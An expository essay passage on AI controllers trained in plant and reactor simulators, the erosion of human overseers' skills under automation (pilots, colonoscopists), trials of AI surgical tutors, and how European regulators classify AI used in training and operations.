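The AI learned on software sold for training operators, though probably not on a model built for that purpose. Yokogawa (2022) identifies the software as OmegaLand, made by its subsidiary Omega Simulation, where Kamada was president. Yokogawa's *Omega Simulation Releases Enhanced Version of OmegaLand Integrated Dynamic Simulation Environment* (2020), published three months after the project started, called OmegaLand the "core element" of the subsidiary's plant training simulator.

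OmegaLand is a general platform, though, for building models of particular plants. Kamada describes training as one of its major uses, alongside plant design and testing control systems. In Yokogawa's account of the trial on the Yokkaichi column, the first step was to generate a plant model from design information. Sakura also says the team built a simulator first, but mentions actual plant data rather than design information. The team may have used both.

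Hasegawa writes that such projects can either modify a simulator made earlier for analysis and training or commission a new one, but he doesn't say which happened at ENEOS. Yokogawa's *Operator Training Simulator* promotes reusing training simulators to improve control strategies. But none of the companies' accounts of the project mentions an existing training simulator for this column.

In an earlier test in 2019, Yokogawa used FKDPP on a real three-tank water system designed for training and experiments in level control.

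Newer versions may not need anything from operator training. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) describe using AI to generate a simulator from two years of a plant's operating history, on which FKDPP is then trained. If this becomes the usual method, a factory that has never trained anyone on a simulator could automate a control loop as easily as one that has.

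### Starting a reactor on the Compact Nuclear Simulator

Korean nuclear researchers used a simulator intended for people. *Development of Nuclear Power Plant Simulator using Shared Memory Variables* (2001) presents the Compact Nuclear Simulator as suitable for basic training of nuclear plant operators, and its software includes an instructor's station. The simulator models a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor. According to *Control automation in the heat-up mode of a nuclear power plant*, researchers had to extend the simulator before an algorithm could learn on it.

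Much of this research concerns start-up, because reactors are already highly automated at full power. Kim, Yang and Lee (2020), in *Re-exploration of pretrained artificial intelligence model for a nuclear power plant*, report that start-up and shutdown take more than 20 hours. They attribute 18% of unintended shutdowns during these operations to human error.

*Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Daeil Lee's 2023 doctoral thesis at Chosun University, covers three tasks. In the first, the controller creates a steam bubble in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. It must keep the pressure between 25 and 29 kilograms per square centimetre as the water heats up. At about 200°C, steam forms at the top of the tank, and the controller must then hold the water level at 50%. The task normally takes eight hours in a real plant.

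*Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers* (2022), an earlier paper on the same task, gives the rewards as

$$r_{\text{level}} = 1 - \frac{\lvert L - 50 \rvert}{50} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{pressure}} = \left(1 - \frac{\lvert P - 27 \rvert}{2}\right)^2$$

where $L$ is the level in per cent and $P$ the pressure. Both rewards are 1 on target. The pressure reward falls to 0 at the limits, and going beyond them ended the attempt. The researchers took these targets from the plant's operating procedures, so the instructions written for human operators became the marking scheme for the machine.

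Training took about 84 hours with 20 copies of the simulator running at once. Each copy needed about half a second to compute a sample, and the researchers sampled once per simulated second. This suggests that each copy ran at only about twice real speed, far slower than the digital twin of London's airspace.

The team compared the learned controller with two sets of PID controllers. They tuned one set with a standard rule from the 1940s and used reinforcement learning to choose the constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ for the other.

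| Controller | Average pressure error (kg/cm²) | Time to reach target pressure | Average level error (percentage points) | Delay in reaching target level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID, standard tuning | 0.32 | 32 min | 9.6 | 144 min |
| PID, tuned by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 10 min | 6.6 | 38 min |
| Learned controller | 0.28 | 10 min | 8.8 | 93 min |

Reinforcement learning was most useful for tuning the older PID controller. This is convenient because nuclear regulators have accepted PID control for decades, and tuning changes only the controller's constants. The fully learned controller's one advantage was that it moved the valves less often, which reduces wear and the risk of failure.

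The second task was to raise the reactor's power from 2% to 100% at 3% an hour, which takes about 33 hours. If-then rules based on the procedures started the pumps and controlled the turbine. A learned policy handled the control rods and the concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so slows the reaction. The result closely matched the established operating strategy.

The third was an emergency. After a coolant leak and an automatic shutdown, the controller had to bring the reactor from 260°C and 80 kg/cm² down to 170°C and 29.5 kg/cm², where the normal shutdown cooling system can take over. Cooling too quickly can damage the reactor vessel, so the procedures set a rate of 55°C an hour, which means the job takes at least 1.6 hours. Training penalized the controller for straying from this cooling path or from the target pressure. After more than 800 practice attempts, it reached the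 required state within the limits in a simulated leak.

These tests compared the software with procedures, an established strategy and other controllers, but not with a human crew. The simulator's readings also lack the noise of real sensors. Daeil Lee warns that real plants may behave differently from the simulator and that licensing is still an unsolved problem.

The Compact Nuclear Simulator is a clear example of a training environment that became useful for autonomy research. The published accounts don't mention trainees' records or instructors' grades, and no AI tutor was involved. Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are now developing AI products for nuclear training, but these came later.

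Researchers are still extending this work. *Development of Autonomous Power-Increase Operation Algorithm for Small Modular Reactor*, which Lee and Kim presented at a conference in July 2026, describes a similar mixture of rules and learning for sites where several small reactors could overload the operators. *Generating Daily Load-Following Operation Scenarios by using Pre-trained Reinforcement Learning* (Bang and Kim, 2026) covers nuclear plants that vary their output each day as the supply of renewable power changes.

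### Why a valve is easier to hand over than a cockpit

The Yokkaichi controller has been in practical use for years, while the air traffic agents and surgical robots remain in the laboratory. One reason is that its task is slow. If operators could leave the valves alone for 15 minutes, they would usually have time to notice and correct a bad setting. A pilot near the runway or a surgeon next to an artery may have only a second or two.

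Success is also easy to measure in a plant. Instruments record the level, the steam used and the purity of the product, whereas the air traffic instructors' idea of assured safety was too subtle for a single formula. Interlocks protect the plant independently of the AI, but nothing comparable can undo a surgeon's cut. A chemical company is also freer to decide how to move a valve, as long as its safety systems stay in place. Reactor control uses similar methods and simulators, but licensing has helped keep learned controllers out of nuclear plants.

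Running a whole plant is a much bigger problem than running one column. ENEOS chose a narrow task with a clear goal and left alone the loops that conventional controllers already handled well. Its staff would like to use FKDPP in the next stage of production, where butadiene becomes rubber, but expect that to be difficult. Separate controllers can also interfere with each other, because adjusting a valve to help one part of a plant may disturb another. Kim, Bae and Lee (2023), in *Strategy to coordinate actions through a plant parameter prediction model*, address this problem for reactor start-up by predicting how the plant's readings will change.

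Rare faults are even harder to simulate accurately. Engineers can check a simulator against years of normal operation, but they have few records of serious accidents and can't cause a major leak to test the model. World Nuclear News' *Korea develops severe accident simulator* reports that South Korea's nuclear operator opened a simulator at its Kori plant specifically for severe accidents. Training on it is only as good as its physics model. A simulator generated from two years of operating history may contain no serious faults at all. The simulation gap is therefore likely to be widest where mistakes would do the most harm.

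If the AI fails, ENEOS staff plan to switch it off and adjust the column's two valves by hand, as they did before. After more than four years of AI control, some of the operators on duty may never have done this routinely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this danger of automation in 1983.

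## What AI training and automation do to the skills of overseers

An overseer watches an automated system and has to notice its errors and step in. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation gives people this job while eroding the skills they need for it. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the most unusual situations with little practice.

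Manual control depends on judging how hard to act and when, and this judgement fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. After a long spell of watching a computer do the work, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people best remember what they use often. Even a well-informed operator needs time to catch up, which a sudden takeover doesn't allow. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

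Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to judge which of its decisions to reject.

Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned by working manually, and that later generations wouldn't have this experience. In Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the column's two valves every 15 minutes until the AI took over, so a recruit who joined later may only have watched the AI adjust them.

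### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's research on industrial plants. Thirty years later, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had nearly 18,000 hours of experience on average. However, only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.)

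The pilots' manual skills were mostly intact. On arrivals flown without either aid, they strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% when the autopilot was flying. With so few pilots, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the route and had them navigate by radio beacons, which they had all once learned to do. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

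The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 15 still followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times. At the first stall warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added power. The pilots could detect a fault but had trouble diagnosing it and deciding what to do, which is most of an overseer's job.

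About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the automation flies, and lose them otherwise. That may be right, but a generally more careful pilot would also score better on both measures. The study found gaps in these pilots' skills, but it can't show how much automation contributed to them, because it had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft.

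### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A study of Polish doctors compares their colonoscopies before and after AI was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for growths that could become cancer. AI can help by drawing a box around anything on the screen that looks like one. Four centres introduced such a system in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

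*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, the main type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

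The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. The later patients were somewhat younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients could still explain the fall. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

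The harm to patients is also uncertain. Advanced adenomas are the ones most likely to become cancer, and the number found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which the researchers told The Hospitalist surprised them. It should be less surprising given that a centre that happens to do unusually well in one three-month period will tend to do less well in the next, with or without AI.

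A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
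|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the result doesn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made no measurable difference to their performance while it was on, and people who barely use a tool have little reason to become dependent on it.

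The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. They also mention eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking polyps, which is consistent with a habit of waiting for the AI's box to appear on the screen. Such a habit could do more harm to an overseer than the Norwegian result suggests, because an overseer has to take over on the day the machine fails, without months to readjust.

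Replying to published criticism, the Polish researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating. One of the letters they were answering, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and with the same title as the study, distinguishes two things that people tend to conflate as "deskilling". The first is deferring to a machine's wrong suggestion, and the second is gradually paying less attention to a task the machine does reliably. The second may be harmless if the attention goes somewhere more useful.

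Some skills can also disappear without much harm. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, recalls in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that he used to worry about young surgeons who trained in keyhole surgery and couldn't open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But these surgeons still did the operations themselves and had those years to find other solutions.

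### AI tutors in simulated brain surgery

Practice could prevent some of this loss, and AI tutors could provide it without taking up an instructor's time. The best-known trials of whether AI tutors teach real skill come from McGill University in Montreal, where medical students practised removing a brain tumour in virtual reality without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The student holds a suction device in the dominant hand and forceps that stop bleeding in the other.

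Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues randomly assigned 70 students to three groups (*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 2022). Each student did five practice operations and then a longer, more realistic one. Between operations, 23 students got feedback from an AI tutor, 24 got it from a senior neurosurgery resident watching remotely, and 23 got none. The tutor assessed the rate of bleeding, the greatest force applied with the forceps, the forceps' acceleration, and the distance between the two instruments.

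A different AI system scored every operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). The scores of students taught by the AI tutor rose from −0.57 to 0.14 over the five practice operations. Students taught by an instructor finished at −0.62 and those with no teacher at −0.56, so neither group had improved.

Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) gave the human instructors a fairer chance in a second trial, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, by putting them in the room. The 97 students who completed it were again in three groups. One group had an instructor who spoke during and after the operation. Another had the AI that had done the scoring in the first trial, which now checked the student's technique five times a second and gave a spoken instruction when the student strayed too far from expert level for a second or more.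 The third group only saw their results after each operation.

In both trials, experts who didn't know how the students had been taught also watched the realistic operation and rated it from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the AI-taught students were ahead of the instructor-taught ones:

| Measure | 2022 trial | 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score, last practice operation | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| AI's score, realistic operation | 0.53 | 0.03 (not significant) |
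| Experts' overall rating, realistic operation | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |

The AI tutors' clearest advantages are mostly on the AI's own scoring scale. In the 2024 trial, the experts rated the AI-taught students higher than the instructor-taught ones at controlling bleeding (4.9 against 3.7), but their overall ratings suggest that the AI taught about as well as an instructor. That is a more modest result than the headline scores indicate, though it would still be very useful because instructors are scarce.

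The AI's scores and the experts' scores also measured rather different things. In the 2024 trial, they correlated at only 0.22. This was partly because the experts disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at just 0.26, far below the 0.59 among the air traffic instructors. With the usual correction for noisy raters, the AI's scores would correlate at about 0.35 with the average of a very large panel, which is still weak.

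Neither trial shows what happens in an operating theatre or a month later. The 2024 trial was a single 90-minute session with no follow-up.

### What the tutor didn't measure

In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023), the McGill team went back to the 2022 recordings to see what else had changed in the students. They compared 180 measures of technique at the start and end of practice. They also had recordings of 14 neurosurgeons doing the same operation.

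Among students taught by the AI, 62 measures changed significantly. Ten of these also changed in students who had no teaching, which leaves 52 that the researchers associate with the tutor. They didn't correct for testing so many measures at once, but chance alone should produce only about nine significant changes in 180 measures, so most of the 52 are probably real.

The AI-taught students did less damage to healthy tissue and reached the surgeons' standard on this, although the tutoring never covered it. But by the end, their dominant hand was moving more slowly than the untaught students', and the gap was about half the surgeons' average speed. They also removed the tumour more slowly than the untaught students, by about a third of the surgeons' average rate. On both measures of speed, the AI-taught students were further from the surgeons than the untaught students were.

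The tutor's lessons on movement covered the other hand and the distance between the instruments. A student can meet all four of the tutor's criteria by working slowly and carefully, and the scoring would not show the drawbacks of doing so. Slowness may be a sensible stage for a beginner, and the human raters gave these students better marks for economy of movement than the untaught group. Still, a human instructor would probably tell a student who was taking too long.

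Combining AI tutoring with expert instruction seems to work better. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of such trials, describes one by Giglio and colleagues in which an expert used the AI's data to personalise the feedback. Students taught this way did better than those taught by the AI alone. They also did better than students whose expert only read out the AI's words, so the benefit came from the expert's judgement, not just from hearing a human voice.

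### Practising with help and performing without it

A good score during practice can be misleading in another way, because the learner may be relying on the tutor. The clearest evidence comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version built to give hints without revealing the answer, and some with no AI. They then took a test without AI.

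KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems than the group without AI but scored about the same on the test. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

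Working in a control room is very different from doing algebra homework, and a flight tutor can't fly the simulator for its student the way a chatbot can do a sum. But a tutor that says "less force" every time the force is too high does part of the student's task by noticing the error. In the second McGill trial, the AI-taught students were ahead while the AI was speaking to them, but they had no significant lead on the AI's own score in the realistic operation, where it was silent.

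*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed colonoscopies well without it, and did so better than conventionally trained colleagues. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

### When the tutor is also the colleague

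Operators may eventually learn from an AI, take an exam it marks, and then spend their careers supervising it or a closely related system. Nobody has studied people in this position. They could plausibly make poor overseers even if the AI taught them well.

An overseer who checks a machine's decision compares it with their own. If both would make the same mistake, the comparison shows nothing wrong. What matters is therefore how often the overseer and the machine are wrong together, as well as how often each is wrong. Suppose the machine misjudges a share $p$ of cases, the overseer would misjudge a share $q$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The share of cases in which an error gets past both of them is

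$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Suppose a machine misjudges 1% of cases and an overseer trained by people would misjudge 5%. If their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), both are wrong in 0.05% of cases, and the overseer misses one in 20 of the machine's errors. Now suppose an AI tutor lowers the overseer's error rate $q$ to 3% but also gives the overseer some of the machine's habits, which raises $\rho$ to 0.2. The overseer would do better on an ordinary exam, but both would be wrong in about 0.37% of cases, so the overseer would miss more than a third of the machine's errors.

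These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $\rho$ for overseers and their tutors. The steps of the argument have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI tutors move people towards the standard they measure | Randomised trials with medical students |
| People also drift in ways the tutor doesn't measure | Follow-up of one of those trials |
| The tutor and the working AI make the same errors | Inferred; likely if they share a model or a simulator |
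| People taught by an AI come to make its errors | Inferred |
| They catch fewer of its errors as a result | Inferred |

A tutor and a working system can end up with the same blind spots in several ways. They might contain the same trained model. A tutor trained to imitate one instructor repeats that instructor's bad habits, and so would an autopilot trained on the same recordings. Even unrelated models could share blind spots if they learn from the same simulator. If the simulator gets a sticking valve's behaviour wrong, the controller learns the wrong response and the operator learns to expect that response.

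Marking makes this worse because a trainee who correctly disagrees with the AI loses marks, which discourages the independence that an overseer needs. Selection could have a similar effect if an AI chose the candidates, although NATS's recruitment simulator, BLADE, doesn't appear to work this way.

People have always shared blind spots with whoever trained them. Controllers from one college all learn the same techniques, and a supervisor from that college may miss the same things they do. AI training could make this worse, because thousands of trainees could learn from identical copies of one model, whereas a college has many instructors who disagree to some extent.

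Knowing how a machine normally behaves makes some of its failures easier to see. An operator who has spent months with an AI will probably recognise when a broken sensor makes it act strangely. So training with the machine might make people better at catching its occasional lapses but worse at catching its consistent mistakes, which look normal to them. Which effect matters more would depend on the machine.

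The argument is also weaker where something other than the AI can determine the right answer. In colonoscopy, a laboratory examines the tissue, so an AI tutor can mark trainees against the laboratory's findings instead of its own assessment. Air traffic control has no equally clear check on whether an instruction was safe.

### An experiment that would test it

Colonoscopy would suit a study of shared blind spots because recordings are plentiful and laboratory results show what was there. Researchers would need two polyp detectors, A and B, trained on different collections of images so that they tend to miss different growths. They would randomly assign trainees to learn from A or B, with each detector marking its trainees' answers against its own findings. Afterwards, all the trainees would supervise both detectors on new recordings and try to catch their errors.

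Let $c_{TS}$ be the share of system $S$'s errors caught by people whom $T$ had taught. The cost of supervising one's own tutor is

$$D = \frac{(c_{BA} - c_{AA}) + (c_{AB} - c_{BB})}{2}$$

If the argument is right, $D$ will be positive, because each group will do worse on the errors of the detector that taught it. $D$ won't change if A is just the better teacher, because its trainees will catch more of both systems' errors, so $c_{AA}$ and $c_{AB}$ will rise together and cancel out. It also won't change if B's errors are just harder to see, because $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BB}$ will both be lower and cancel out.

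A third group, taught by people and marked against the laboratory results, would show whether learning from either AI is worse than ordinary training. Even if $D$ were positive, AI-taught trainees might be skilful enough to catch more errors overall than those taught by people. In that case, the positive $D$ would be a reason to use a different AI as the tutor rather than give up on AI tutoring.

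The errors would have to be ones the detectors actually make, because errors the researchers invented would have no particular connection with what each detector had taught. They would also have to be frequent enough to count, perhaps several in each hour of video, whereas a real overseer may wait weeks for one. People would therefore be more alert than they are at work, and the experiment would probably overestimate how many errors both groups catch in practice.

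### Simulators as the remedy

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift to maintain their manual skill. If that was impossible, the company would have to provide a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

The strongest argument for training overseers with AI is that automation takes practice away, and a simulator with an AI tutor can give it back at low cost. A simulator can also offer practice that the job never did. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that surgeons may finish training without having met some catastrophic complications often enough to respond reliably, and that simulation can let them practise these deliberately. The simulator used to train the AI to control the column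 in Yokkaichi could presumably train new operators too.

Simulators are a limited remedy, though, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Results from the Boeing 747 study support this. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect the airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and never teach pilots to deal with unfamiliar ones. An AI that generates a different fault each time could help, if it isn't limited to faults the working system can already handle.

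Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already require regular practice. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators on specific manual tasks, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings, a failure that 15 of the 16 pilots had trouble with. American reactor operators take an operating test every year as part of a requalification programme that lasts up to two years.

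Other rules count time on the job. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep a licence active, and British air traffic controllers must work at least 14 hours a month. Such rules made sense when people on shift did the work themselves. If an AI controls the plant or the airspace, a person could meet the requirement without making any decisions. Rules for overseers would have to count decisions made without the AI, or require tests with it switched off.

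Medicine has much less of this. A doctor who uses AI for every colonoscopy generally doesn't have to show that they can still do one without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. Some employers are starting to act on their own. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees.

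When the AI is good, people who practise without it do worse work while it is off. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If that difference is typical, then among every 100 patients they examine without AI for practice, there are seven or eight whose polyps the AI would have helped them find. Simulated practice avoids this harm, and it becomes more valuable as the working AI improves. Bainbridge argued similarly in 1983 that the most successful automation in industrial plants, which rarely needs human intervention, may also require the most spending on operator training.

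## Should the deployment of an AI tutor count as a capability milestone?

A capability milestone is an observable event that forecasters or regulators treat as evidence that AI has reached a given level of ability. Regulators need early warning of automation because they take years to write safety rules and employers take years to retrain staff. The launch of an AI tutor is easy to notice and may come long before any machine does the job alone. But it is a useful warning only if tutors seldom appear in professions where autonomy is still far off.

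### How to measure a milestone

Let $A$ be the claim that autonomy is near in some profession, meaning that within ten years a system will do the job in routine service with nobody approving its decisions or standing by. Let $E$ be the event that might count as a milestone. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\neg A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

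where $\neg A$ means that autonomy is not near. The fraction after the equals sign is the likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the event is if autonomy is near than if it isn't. An event that would happen either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind.

In an invented example, autonomy is near in 10 of 100 professions, and companies launch AI tutors in 9 of those 10 and in 54 of the other 90. The ratio of the two launch rates is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Autonomy is near in 9 of the 63 professions with tutors, so a launch raises the estimated probability that autonomy is near in a given profession from 10% to about 14%.

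Now suppose that an AI passes the operators' exam in 6 of the 10 professions where autonomy is near and in 9 of the other 90. The ratio is 60% to 10%, or 6. Autonomy is near in 6 of the 15 professions with a pass, so a pass raises the estimate to 40%. The exam gives 9 false alarms, compared with 54 for the tutors, but it misses 4 of the 10 professions where autonomy is near, while the tutors miss only one.

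Updating again with every new product would be a mistake. Five launches with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 7.6 and raise the estimate to 46%, but only if the launches were independent. They have common causes, such as a better language model that makes tutors cheap for everyone to build. Once one company has launched a tutor, competitors will probably follow whether or not autonomy is near.

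### Tutors, exams and shadow trials compared

Nobody has estimated these ratios from data, and there are too few cases to do it, so the figures below are illustrative guesses. A shadow trial, like the one Bluebird planned, tests an AI on live data without letting it act.

| Event | Hypothetical ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A company launches an AI tutor | 1.5 | 14% |
| Developers begin a live shadow trial | 3 | 25% |
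| An AI passes an unseen, closed-loop operator exam | 6 | 40% |
| An AI completes a shadow trial and experts accept its decisions | 10 | 53% |

Even a ratio of 1.5 may be too high for a tutor. Employers buy AI tutors because human instructors are scarce and expensive, whether or not the job being taught is about to be automated. A tutor can also be useful with very little skill at the job. For example, the Lockheed Martin flight instructor can check a landing against the manual but can't land an aircraft. Computer opponents should get a higher ratio because they have to fight well to be useful for practice.

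An exam pass is better evidence of capability than deployment as a tutor, because the AI has to do the work itself and handle the consequences of its own actions. The air traffic college's exam would be hard to pass by luck. According to Carvell and colleagues, instructors expect real students to get close to full marks in each exercise, and one perceived safety error often reduces a grade severely. The Bluebird agents have not yet passed the exam.

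How much a pass should count depends on what is delaying autonomy. If AI lacks the skill, it will rarely pass in professions where autonomy is distant, and the ratio will be high. But if the obstacle is certification or liability, AI may pass exams in many professions where nobody will let it work unsupervised, and the ratio will be close to 1. Medicine already looks somewhat like this. Google's AMIE outscored doctors in exams with actors playing patients, yet a doctor watched all its conversations with real patients. A ratio of 6 therefore seems more plausible for air traffic control than for medicine.

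To begin a shadow trial, developers need a live data feed and the cooperation of the organisation that does the real work. Starting one therefore shows serious interest, but the system may still turn out to be poor. A successful trial is much stronger evidence, since the AI has coped with real traffic or a real plant. The controller in Yokkaichi went through similar checks before it took over the valves, but that is a single case, and the company had wanted an automatic controller from the start.

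An AI that passes an exam is also more likely to do well in a shadow trial, so a forecaster who sees both results shouldn't multiply 6 by 10.

### What Europe's aviation regulator counts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority people give it. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning defines six levels. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | Division of work | Example in air traffic control |
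|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI gathers or analyses information | It highlights two aircraft on converging paths |
| 1B | AI supports a person's choice of action | It suggests a new heading |
| 2A | AI acts under a person's direction | It sends a heading that the controller chose |
| 2B | AI decides and acts under full oversight | It separates aircraft while a controller watches and can override it |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, and a person monitors remotely | It runs the sector while a controller elsewhere keeps an eye on it |
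| 3B | AI decides and acts with no supervision | It runs the sector alone |

Only Level 3B is full autonomy in the strict sense. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for software that processes information but has no direct user and no link to a decision.

These levels follow the order in which most of the industry plans to introduce AI, from assistance to greater autonomy. The assistance is for pilots and controllers at work, so tutoring is not a stage in the sequence. An AI examiner that could fail student pilots without an instructor checking its decisions would be highly autonomous at marking, but it might still be unable to fly an aircraft.

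EASA has given training less attention than operations. The 2024 guidance recommends using AI in aircrew training first for ground lessons and simulator tasks, and notes that the existing aircrew regulation is not intended to certify products. It includes detailed examples of AI for landing, taxiing and aircraft inspection, but the example under "Assessment of training performance" is left to be developed later. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still lists such assessment as one of the agency's concrete uses for AI.

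The agency's 2026 paper suggests how it might treat such tools. If people fully and independently verify a tool's outputs, an approved organisation may not need to have it qualified (formally shown to be fit for its purpose). If a safety-related activity relies on outputs that nobody verifies, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. By this principle, regardless of how well the software itself can fly, an AI that drafts comments for an instructor would need little scrutiny, while one that decides who gets a licence would need a lot.

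EASA is still developing its rules for operational AI. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026 it released new draft guidance for comment, which covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems for the first time (EASA, 2026). The 2024 guidance excludes learned components from the most safety-critical functions for now, so a learned autopilot whose failure could be catastrophic has no ordinary route to approval under it.

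### What the EU's AI Act counts

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates what people have learned in schools and vocational training, even when it is used to steer their further learning, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. AI for recruiting workers or evaluating their performance is also high-risk.

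The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives software that proposes grades counting towards a final evaluation as an example of high-risk AI. A learning assistant that mainly gives feedback is also high-risk if teachers later use its reports to decide grades. A language app that corrects people's mistakes is not high-risk if they use it by choice and it doesn't lead to a qualification. The Commission's *Employment* similarly excludes software that gives employees private feedback on voluntary training, but it classifies a system that tests the eyesight and reactions of would-be pilots as high-risk.

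An AI that marks student controllers for their licences would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act, while the same model would probably not be if it only gave them private advice. A compulsory tutor that chooses each trainee's next exercise is harder to classify, because it steers learning but may never award a grade. Keeping an instructor in charge wouldn't exempt a system. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the intended purpose, regardless of human involvement.

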